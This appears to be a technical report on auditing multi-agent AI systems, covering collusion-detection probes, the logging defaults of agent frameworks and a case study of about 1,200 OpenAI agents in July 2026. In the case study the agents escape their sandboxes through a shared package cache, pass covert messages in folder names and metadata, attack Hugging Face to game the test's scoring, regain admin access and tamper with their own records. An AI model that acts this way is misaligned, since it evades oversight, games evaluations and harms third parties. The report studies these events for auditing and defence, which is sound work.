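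Probes also have practical weaknesses. When colluders knew that a monitor was reading their activations and had been instructed to evade it, one version of the detector caught 55% of the attempts, down from 87%. In another research group's recordings, where agents had colluded openly and without instructions, the probe did no better than chance, while a word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89. Monitoring activations therefore supplements a good text log but doesn't replace it. It also requires access to every model's internals, which most companies' interfaces don't provide.

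Most probes need labelled examples of collusion, which an auditor may not have for a new kind of collusion. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) avoids this need by using the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to say. The method looks for two agents that share more concepts with each other than with the rest of the group. On NARCBench's main scenarios, its average AUROC was 0.921, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples.

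The method assumes that all honest agents have the same role. In scenarios where agents had different jobs, such as a developer and several reviewers, honest agents also shared concepts related to their work, and the AUROC fell to 0.519. In a group of four, the method also can't distinguish the colluding pair from the other two agents. Since only the colluding pair had secret instructions, the method, like the other probes, may partly be detecting the instructions rather than the collusion. Testing it on agents that receive the instructions but refuse to collude would show how large this effect is.

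### Complete logs that nobody can read

*Beyond tokens* reviews systems in which agents exchange their internal states instead of text. If two agents run on the same model, one could send the other its activations, or a cache of numbers the model has already computed from earlier text. This can save the first agent from writing a message and the second from reading it.

Suppose the Checker sends its correction to the Writer as a block of activations. The log could record the sender, the receiver, the time and every activation value. Whichever medium carried the block, an auditor could prove that the Writer received exactly that block, but could not look up whether the correction included the figure 2.4 million.

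With access to the same model, the auditor could still test whether the Writer used the block by replacing it with one from a run in which the Checker found no error. But this test alone wouldn't reveal what information the block contained, including anything the auditor hadn't thought to test for.

The Jacobian lens might provide a partial translation. For 86 of Molinari and Bettineschi's 100 colluders, the lens translated activations from just before the reply into words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. It did the same for 33 of the 100 when the agents had honest instructions instead, so such words can help an auditor decide where to look but are weak evidence for an accusation. These agents communicated in text, and activations that agents exchange could be harder or easier to translate.

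Even when the text is readable, an auditor can't assume that what influenced a decision also supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, draws this distinction. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it. In the revenue example, the Collector's 4.2 million may have caused the Writer's sentence, but the company's accounts don't support it. Evidence that the Writer used the figure can help show only influence. To check support, the auditor has to understand the claim and compare it with the accounts. None of the benchmarks the survey catalogs tests this whole chain.

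Choosing messages or shared state therefore doesn't give an auditor evidence of whether an agent used the information it received or what that information meant, but developers can make both kinds of evidence easier to get. If they save the exact input and model version for every step, an auditor can rerun the steps. If they also keep the original documents and have agents communicate in plain text, the auditor can check whether what the agents told each other was true.

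## How current agent frameworks connect agents and what they record

Most developers connect their agents with a framework, a library that runs the agents, carries information between them and often keeps some kind of record. What an auditor can find out after a failure therefore depends heavily on the framework's defaults. Most frameworks mix messages with shared state, as many Scala programmers mixed actors with threads.

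### LangGraph

LangGraph, made by LangChain, is the best-known framework built on shared state. The developer defines a graph whose nodes, such as calls to an agent, read and update the shared state. The nodes run in rounds called super-steps. All the nodes in a round start from the same state, and LangGraph merges their updates at the end. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a checkpointer saves a snapshot of the state at each super-step and groups the snapshots into threads, typically one per conversation.

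These snapshots can partly replace a read log. In the revenue example, suppose the Collector reports 4.2 million in round 1, and the Checker and the Writer both run in round 2. Both start from the snapshot containing 4.2 million, so the Writer can't have received the correction. If the Writer runs in round 3 instead, its starting state contains the corrected figure, 2.4 million. An auditor can work this out because LangGraph controls when each node gets the state, whereas nothing controls when agents read an open folder.

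It is less certain which agent made each write. ScyllaDB's *LangGraph*, a database company's guide to storing the snapshots, shows tables that identify each write by its thread, checkpoint and task. A task is one execution of a node, so if a node contains several agents, these keys don't show which of them made the write.

LangGraph also has a second kind of shared state. LangChain describes "stores", separate from the graph's state, which hold facts and preferences that several threads use. If an agent in one conversation saves a wrong figure in a store and an agent in another conversation reads it, the snapshots of the graph's state may not include either event. Snapshots are also optional unless the developer uses LangChain's own server, which saves them automatically.

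### Frameworks built on messages

Microsoft's AutoGen is closest to the actor model. In its core runtime, every agent has an identifier, and agents send messages directly to each other or publish them to topics that other agents subscribe to. The runtime delivers all these messages, so it is a natural place to mediate them. In April 2026, Microsoft released Agent Framework 1.0, which combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit. Its workflows still send messages, but along connections that the developer defines and in rounds like LangGraph's. They can also save checkpoints and use shared state. Because the workflows run in rounds, events can happen in fewer possible orders than with AutoGen's mailboxes.

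MetaGPT imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as product manager and engineer. The agents publish structured messages to a message pool, and each subscribes to the kinds it needs. Each message includes its sender and the action that produced it. But the agents put their documents and code in shared files, and the pool doesn't show who opened them.

OpenAI's Agents SDK is built around handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), handoffs and tracing are built in, but the deployer must add a lineage record, which would show where data came from. The trace covers model calls, tool calls and handoffs, and the SDK sends it to OpenAI by default. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026), which compared several frameworks on business tasks, disabled tracing to limit data transfers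 to outside companies.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that Google published in 2025 for agents built by different companies. One agent sends another a message or a task and gets results back, without either having access to the other's memory or tools. The protocol standardizes how agents communicate but not what they log. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system that uses A2A between agents and another protocol, MCP, between agents and tools. If each agent in such a system writes its own log, an auditor has to join the logs afterwards, which is easier if the agents send a common trace identifier with their messages.

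### Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature in which a lead session starts several teammates, each with its own context. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes mailboxes and a shared task list, with file locks that prevent two teammates from claiming the same task at once. Teammates can also edit the same project files, but the guide warns that two teammates editing one file will overwrite each other's work.

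Each mailbox is a JSON file in a local directory, much like the inbox folders described earlier. Claude Code reports a message as sent once it has written it to the recipient's file, so a message reported as sent may not have been handled. When Claude Code reads a mailbox, it removes entries that don't match the message format. The guide doesn't mention any check on who wrote the remaining entries.

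In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a classifier reviews every message between agents before delivery and can block it. This review doesn't cover what agents learn from each other's files.

When a Claude Code teammate wants to do something that requires permission, the request appears in the lead session for a human to answer. But when a teammate in planning mode sends its plan to the lead for approval, Claude Code approves it immediately, without the lead reviewing it. An auditor who found only the word "approved" could wrongly conclude that somebody had read the plan.

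Claude Code also deletes the directory containing the mailboxes when the session ends, but it keeps the task list and the session transcripts for a period the user can configure. After the session, an auditor has to reconstruct the messages from the transcripts.

### Large teams that share a repository

Some of the largest published experiments used hardly any messages. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agents worked in separate containers and shared a repository in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first claim, and the second agent had to pick another. The agents had no leader and no other way to communicate.

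After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in model costs, the agents had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The task files worked well as long as there were many separate tasks. But compiling the kernel was a single large task, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent looked for bugs in different files.

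Cursor, which makes a code editor, had more trouble with locks. Its agents first coordinated through a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it, and 20 agents worked only as fast as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent read it, much as Khan's server does. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks because no agent was responsible for them. Cursor finally divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them without coordinating with each other. In about a week, such a team wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code.

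These projects show that shared files can support very large teams, at least for software that automated tests can check. They didn't test auditing, but Git gives an auditor every committed version, with an author's name, a time and a link to the previous version. The name comes from the agent's settings, though, so all the agents may have the same one.

Git doesn't record who read a file. The closest record is each commit's link to the previous version. If the Writer commits its summary directly on top of a version that contains the corrected revenue figure, its copy of the repository had the correction, though the Writer may not have opened the file. But developers often "rebase" a change, which moves it on top of newer work. The history then suggests that the Writer started with information that arrived after it had finished writing.

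In Carlini's setup, the script that started each session named the session's log after the latest commit, so the log showed which version of the files the agent had started with. Most projects don't link logs to commits in this way. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out that commits and requests to merge code show only the end of a coding session. By default, none of the systems it examined had a session identifier that works across tools, a task identifier or a record of whether the session's work was accepted.

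### What each system records

The table's entries apply when the system's standard checkpoints, logging or tracing are on, and they exclude anything a developer adds. "Not stated" means Anthropic's guide to agent teams doesn't give that information.

| System | Medium | Writer | Reader | Earlier versions | Order | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Shared state | Task, not necessarily agent | Can often be inferred from snapshots | Yes | By round | The answer, but not who gave it |
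| AutoGen's core runtime | Messages | Yes | Yes, for deliveries | No shared state | Order of log entries | Only as ordinary messages |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Messages and shared state | Yes, for messages | Yes, for messages | Yes, in checkpoints | By round | The answer, but not who gave it |
| MetaGPT | Message pool and shared files | Yes, for messages | Subscriptions only | Messages stay in the pool | Order in the pool | No standard record |
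| A2A | Messages | From the login, not the message | From the connection | Optional task history | Within one task | The answer, but not who gave it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Handoffs | Yes | Yes, as model inputs | In the saved inputs | Start and end times | The decision, but not who made it |
| Claude Code's agent teams | Mailboxes, task list and shared files | Not stated | Mailbox owner; reads not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
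| Git repository | Shared files | Name from the settings | No | Yes, if committed | Partial, from links between versions | No; the hosting site may record reviews |

The column for human approvals is the weakest. Several frameworks can pause until a human answers, but an answer such as "yes" doesn't identify who gave it. The log also needs to show what the person approved. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts permissions as recorded only if the log includes what the agent was allowed to do. Without that information, an auditor may know that somebody approved a payment but not whether the approval covered the amount the agent paid.

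### OpenTelemetry

Many frameworks can also export their records in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracking what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and usually a parent, which is the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define spans for running an agent, calling a model and using a tool. AAIF's *Agent observability* shows how these form a tree, with the whole run at the root. For the revenue example with a shared file, the tree might look like this:

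```
run: prepare the summary
├── agent: Collector
│   ├── model call
│   └── tool call: write figures.txt
├── agent: Checker
│   ├── tool call: read figures.txt
│   ├── model call
│   └── tool call: write figures.txt
└── agent: Writer
    ├── tool call: read figures.txt
    └── model call
```

The tree shows which operation started which, but not how data moved between them. No branch connects the Checker's correction to the Writer's reading of the file. An auditor can compare the times of the two operations, but if they overlapped, the times don't show which version the Writer got. Developers can add links between spans, but the standard doesn't create them just because two agents used the same file.

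A record of the text the Writer read would settle the matter, but the conventions make recording the contents of prompts and answers optional, partly because these can be private. Products differ in what they record. *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents*, a field test by the security company Kovrr, found that four of five agents recorded the shell commands they ran and the output. If an agent opens a file with such a command, the recorded output is a read record that includes the text itself.

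A complete tree can still be a poor audit record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that tools for monitoring agents don't address who was responsible or whether anyone altered the evidence. A dashboard that shows every prompt and tool name is inadequate for an audit if it omits approvals or the caller's identity. *Soei* (2026) found a related weakness in some local dashboards for coding agents, which accepted changes from unidentified programs.

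Two research systems come closer to a full read record. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents TRACE, which saves the complete context before every model call, along with tool calls and file changes. An auditor can then see what the model received and whether the surrounding program dropped a message. TRACE also saves the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, since the same name doesn't always lead to the same model.

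*AgentLoupe* (2026) works at the level of the operating system. It labels each exchange with a language model and attaches the label to the files and network connections the agent then uses. If another process later opens one of those files, that process gets the label too. This could connect the Checker's correction to the Writer without any change to the framework. But the label shows only that the Writer's process opened the file, not that the model used the figure.

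### A study of four widely used frameworks

Researchers from universities, civil society and industry also found that the four most widely used agent frameworks had no persistent agent identifiers and no record of which humans had approved which tasks. This comes from Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), a French summary of an opinion piece that MIT Technology Review published on October 29. The piece compares this to a bank whose thousand employees get new badges every day, with no record of which manager approved what.

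The summary alone is weak evidence because it doesn't name the four frameworks or explain how the researchers tested them, and AI agents wrote it without a human checking it before publication. But both findings fit the frameworks' documentation. In Claude Code, for example, the team's name comes from the session's identifier, and the file that lists the members disappears when the session ends. If a user starts a teammate called "researcher" on Monday and another on Tuesday, the guide describes nothing that connects the two.

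The two may have the same role but different models, instructions and memories, so it isn't obvious what should connect them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why people want to identify agents at all, and what this means for the people the agents act for. For an audit, a stable name is useful mainly if it leads to the model version, the instructions and the person responsible at the time. Standards for this are at an early stage. In November 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, held an exploratory session on tracing agents' delegation and interactions.

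### What investigators want developers to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training data or a flawed system prompt), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). They identify three kinds of information an investigator would need to test these explanations: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They want developers and deployers to retain this information and give it to investigators on request, because public incident reports usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history.

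The second and third parts are easy to forget. In one of their examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the program around the model doesn't show it all the error messages. A log of the agent's actions would make this look like carelessness. To find the cause, the investigator needs to know how the surrounding program selects text for the model. With several agents, the investigator also needs to know the rules that determine which messages and parts of a shared store each agent gets.

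In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a bank would find it impractical to retain and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They recommend recording less detail and concentrating on the riskiest uses, and give the example of network monitoring, which may log one packet in a thousand. By the earlier estimate, storage is probably not the main obstacle, since processing the logs and having people review the alerts costs more.

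Sampling also works badly for tracing influence. If a system logs a random half of all interactions, a chain of four interactions has only a 1 in 16 chance of being logged in full. For important tasks, it seems better to keep a complete log and save money on the analysis. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic did this with its filters for harmful outputs. It ran a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious cases, which reduced the extra computing from 23% to about 1%.

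Privacy is a stronger reason for limiting what is logged. *Soei* found 1,326 records containing secrets in its data from real sessions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that exhaustive logs can collect more about workers and users than a dispute requires, yet be useless to an injured person who can't access them. It reserves the term "accountability evidence" for records that connect an action to the responsible person, the rule that applied and a procedure that can change the outcome.

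### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and overseeing its operation. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

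The Act doesn't require a separate record of each agent's reads, writes or messages. An agent's action has to be in the log only if it is relevant to one of the Act's purposes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the Act "does not mandate agentic action logging". Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool that checks companies' documents against the Act, is more specific than Article 12 and looks for a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output and an operator's identifier in every log.

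These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to delay them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that used agent teams in such a system would have to change some defaults before then. For example, if the mailboxes contained events that the Act covers, the company would need to save them before Claude Code deletes the mailboxes at the end of the session.

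## Case report: reconstructing what about 1,200 agents did through a shared cache

Agent frameworks log the channels that developers planned. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unplanned channel, and outside investigators later had to work out which agents had written what, which had read it and what followed.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw. It started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other, but the agents all installed software through the same package server, Artifactory, and shared its cache. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

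On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible realized that it could create folders in the cache and that other agents could see the folders' names. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. By July 13, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached private data and source code by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems and using login credentials that people had exposed online. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring program. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

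### Two records that were not audit logs

The fullest account of the agents' communication is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and relied mainly on two sources of data.

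The first was a copy of the part of the cache that served as the main message board. It held about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million had names starting with "zz". The agents used this prefix because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so these messages came first. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, since a folder name can hold only a short text. The investigators' software grouped fragments with matching names, put them in order and tried to decode the result. It identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. About 63,000 other entries were individual messages.

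The second source was a set of about 1,300 agent transcripts. The two records had different strengths:

| Question | Message board | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote a message? | Only the name the agent gave itself, if any | The agent whose transcript contains the action |
| Who read it? | No record | Agents whose tools returned the text |
| When? | A time for each entry | Only the approximate start and end of each run |
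| What did the reader do next? | Only what it posted | Its reasoning and later actions |
| Did agents also communicate elsewhere? | No record | Yes, if the transcript is in the set |

For one exchange, the investigators had a write record, a read record and some evidence that the new agent used what it read. On July 9, this agent found that it had the same task as the agent that had started the board, and it posted a request for that agent's notes. The older agent posted them as an encoded file, which appeared on the board as a series of text fragments. The new agent's transcript showed that it read the notes and then decided not to repeat a piece of work because the older agent had already done it.

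### Finding out how much was missing

The investigators did not have all of this data from the start:

| Visit | Board entries | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | About 80, then about 285 |
| August 5–6 | 1.2 million | About 285 |
| August 15–16 | 1.2 million | About 1,300 |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators could not tell directly from these transcripts how many others were missing, so they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent.

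Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched again more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%. The exact number mattered less than the conclusion that most of the agents' activity in the attack was missing from the transcripts.

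OpenAI responded by inviting the investigators back and giving them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the set included every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13, from the two models involved, that contained the board's location followed by "zz". A simple rule like this is better for an audit than a search for suspicious steps, which finds only the kinds of behavior that investigators already know about. The resulting set also includes agents that read the board but never took part in the attack.

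With the full set, the investigators repeated the test on 100 new messages. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message and tried other approaches if the first search failed. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message or started a script that posted it, but not the action itself.

METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. The second estimate fits the sample, since 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true share between about 86% and 97%. The first is slightly stronger than the sample can support, because even if all 99 matches are right, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

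The test also cannot detect a missing transcript from an agent that never posted, because it starts from messages. Such an agent could still have read the board and acted on what it found.

### What each record revealed about the other

The messages that the investigators couldn't match to an action revealed gaps in the transcripts. Some were posted up to three and a half hours after the sending agent's transcript ended, so those transcripts were probably cut short. Others were posted during periods that a container reset later erased from the transcript. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent works, and a reset returned the agent's memory and transcript to an earlier state. The messages it had posted since that earlier state stayed on the board. One agent found messages under its own name and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

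The investigators used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Without the board, this loss would have been hard to notice, because a transcript that returns to an earlier state can still look continuous.

The transcripts in turn revealed communication missing from the dump. Agents had also left messages in another part of the cache, in the descriptive fields attached to cached items, and in requests for web pages with made-up names. Some shared files through outside services or through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. METR had a similar impression but did not check this figure carefully.

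The investigators found one of these side channels, messages in descriptive fields, by accident. They had AI models search all the transcripts for communication outside the main board, but this search missed those messages. A different search for attempts to delete or edit messages found them. There may have been other channels that no search was designed to find.

That second search also showed that agents had tried to delete or edit messages on the board. METR saw no attempt succeed, but the investigators couldn't rule out changes because OpenAI made the dump on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the server. A copy made while the board was in use, and kept where the agents couldn't reach it, would have shown whether they had changed any messages.

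### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts listed each agent's actions in order but did not timestamp each one. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the timestamps within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them.

Agents sometimes found out the time themselves, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a web page with a fresh timestamp. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and assumed that the entries between two of them were evenly spaced. If entry *k* lies between entry *k*₁ at time *t*₁ and entry *k*₂ at time *t*₂, its estimated time is

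*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *k*₁) / (*k*₂ − *k*₁)

Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:30 at entry 160. Entry 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:10. The estimate would be wrong if a single command between those two entries had taken most of the half hour.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These figures somewhat understate the typical error because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had another close by. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The known times among them were correct to within seconds, and the estimates between known times were correct to within minutes.

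This is accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to the attack within a few hours on July 11. It often can't show which of two agents acted first when they did the same thing within a minute of each other. In that case, a message between them is better evidence of the order than clock times, since one agent must write it before the other can read it.

The same reasoning can reveal errors. The analysis dated one event to before the board existed, even though agents developed that kind of activity through the board. METR concluded that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the software had misclassified the event.

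### Names that anyone could use

Before July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login for Artifactory, so nobody could have told the agents apart by the login in a server log. OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, but agents could still use parts of the server without logging in. The only sign on the board of who wrote a message was therefore the name that the agent put in it.

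These names confused the investigators for weeks. Many messages included the word PHASEONE, which the investigators took for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that coordinated much of the others' work. They had also been unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. With the full set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer, and they found that the names were usually consistent.

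The agents also had trouble with names. On July 13, one of them admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. An agent would post a public key with its name, and others could use the key to check that later messages came from the same source.

By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the individual messages on the board. A signature showed that whoever had posted the key had also signed the message, but nothing linked the key to a particular run in OpenAI's system. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

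### Working out who read what

The board didn't record reads, so all evidence about readers came from the transcripts. Even in the transcripts, "read" is ambiguous. By the evening of July 9, a full list of the folders on the board came to 14 megabytes. If a server log showed that an agent had requested this list, that would be another case of dependence explosion, because the agent would count as a possible reader of thousands of messages, most of which it probably never considered.

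The investigators used a narrower definition, under which a message counted as read only if the agent had done something substantial with it. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through each transcript in sections and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. The model also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each message had changed what the reader did. Software then matched the messages agents had read with those others had written.

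The result covered about 110,000 messages, more than the board contained. Some were duplicates, and many were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. METR still considered the collection fairly representative. Investigators could use it to follow chains of influence. In a random sample of 30 agents, for example, nine had received an assignment directly or indirectly from the coordinator PHASEONE.

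The influence ratings are only a model's judgement. Rerunning the agents' steps would have been a better test, but about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the incident, so their steps could not be rerun.

Some of the agents' decisions depended on no one objecting. Agents on the board customarily announced risky plans so that others could veto them. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. On the board, this would appear as a proposal without a veto, which could mean that the others agreed or that none of them had seen it. An auditor can tell which from the transcripts, but only for agents whose transcripts cover those 40 seconds.

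### An audit that depended on AI

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, the whole set would be 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly 2 billion words. One person reading 250 words per minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read it all. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens per minute, so a model could in principle read the whole set once in under seven minutes.

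They therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents, mainly versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated that this used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. These agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior, including attempts to evade security checks and attempts to warn a human. The search for warnings found three to six agents that had considered alerting someone, but none that did.

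The AI agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The classifier that sorted messages by project could not reliably separate two important categories, so the investigators merged them. The AI agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings, and the investigators did not have time to read all of it.

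Bias was harder to detect. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarized the incident didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved of the behavior.

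The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the model was examining other copies of itself. They saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, although both models could miss the same things.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well models do this kind of work. They used transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled, and set each AI auditor so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. The best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. They concluded that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behavior is, but not yet suitable when catching nearly every case is very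 important.

That distinction also applies to METR's findings. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack would not change much if the AI agents classifying the transcripts had gotten a few dozen wrong, but one missed case would overturn the finding that no agent alerted a human. Tracing influence between agents is probably harder than Hall and Thompson's test, in which the evidence of misbehavior was in a single transcript.

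### OpenAI's own report and the limits on access

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as METR's. It covers a longer period, starting with the first file an agent wrote to Artifactory in April, and draws on information about OpenAI's infrastructure that the outside investigators could not access directly. It contains much less about what the agents told each other. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report includes neither the prompt OpenAI gave the agents nor any of the real messages its staff had shown at a security conference.

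The two reports mostly agree on the times of events they both cover. OpenAI dates the discovery of the exposed Hugging Face credentials to 09:41 on July 10, and METR to about 09:40. OpenAI dates the first commands that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers to 16:07 on July 11, and METR to about 16:00. This agreement gives some support to METR's estimated times, although METR used OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details of the attack. The reports differ on the number of credentials, which is 14 in OpenAI's and two in METR's.

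They also seem to disagree about when the board began. OpenAI gives 16:01 on July 8 for the first message, and METR gives about 23:00. According to METR, the agent that started the board had learned to create folders seven hours before it used one to ask for help, so OpenAI may have counted the agent's first test folder as a message. METR also found an earlier, smaller board that agents were using by 17:00 that day. The reports may define a message differently, which an auditor who compared only the two times might mistake for an error.

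METR found that some agents had altered parts of their own record in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. Until somebody compares those logs, an auditor shouldn't treat either one as a perfect copy of what happened.

The terms of the outside investigation drew criticism. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The questions did not cover OpenAI's response, its planned fixes, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important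 to METR's conclusions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies investigate what motivated such misbehavior and how those motives arose from training, ideally with independent researchers in charge. But METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. Critics saw this dependence on a company's goodwill as a reason not to call the investigation independent.

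The restrictions affect some conclusions more than others. METR's account of who wrote to whom rests on nearly complete data for one week, and OpenAI expanded the data twice after the investigators pointed out gaps. But the report can't show whether similar boards existed in other projects, and its evidence for why the agents acted as they did comes mainly from their own written reasoning.

### Isolation and coverage

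The cache helped the auditors because it preserved the agents' messages. A week after the main events, it still held tens of thousands of them, including some that cannot be traced to any surviving transcript. If the agents had communicated over unlogged direct network connections, each message would have survived only in the transcripts of the agents involved.

The same persistence helped later agents. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the cache and used it to regain administrator access to the server. As in Linda's tuple space, the writers and readers did not need to run at the same time.

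This case does not show that shared state is easier or harder to audit than messages. The agents used the cache to build a rough message system. At least 24,000 messages named a sender or recipient in a recognizable way, and some agents set up inbox folders because the main list had become too long. Authors and readers were missing from the record because of how this server handled access. A message server that accepted anonymous posts would have had the same gap in authorship, and a server like Khan's in front of the store would have closed most of both gaps.

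The more basic problem was coverage, because OpenAI had not given these agents any way to communicate with each other, and even a complete log of their planned interactions would have been empty. This is Lampson's confinement problem on a large scale, with a package server as the shared resource.

Closing one route did not stop agents from passing messages. They had used an earlier version of the board since May, posting notes as files. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a new copy of Artifactory, which erased the old board, and also restricted what agents could do with the server. Two days later, agents were writing messages in folder names. An analysis in Kemmerer's style would have listed file contents and folder names as separate possible channels.

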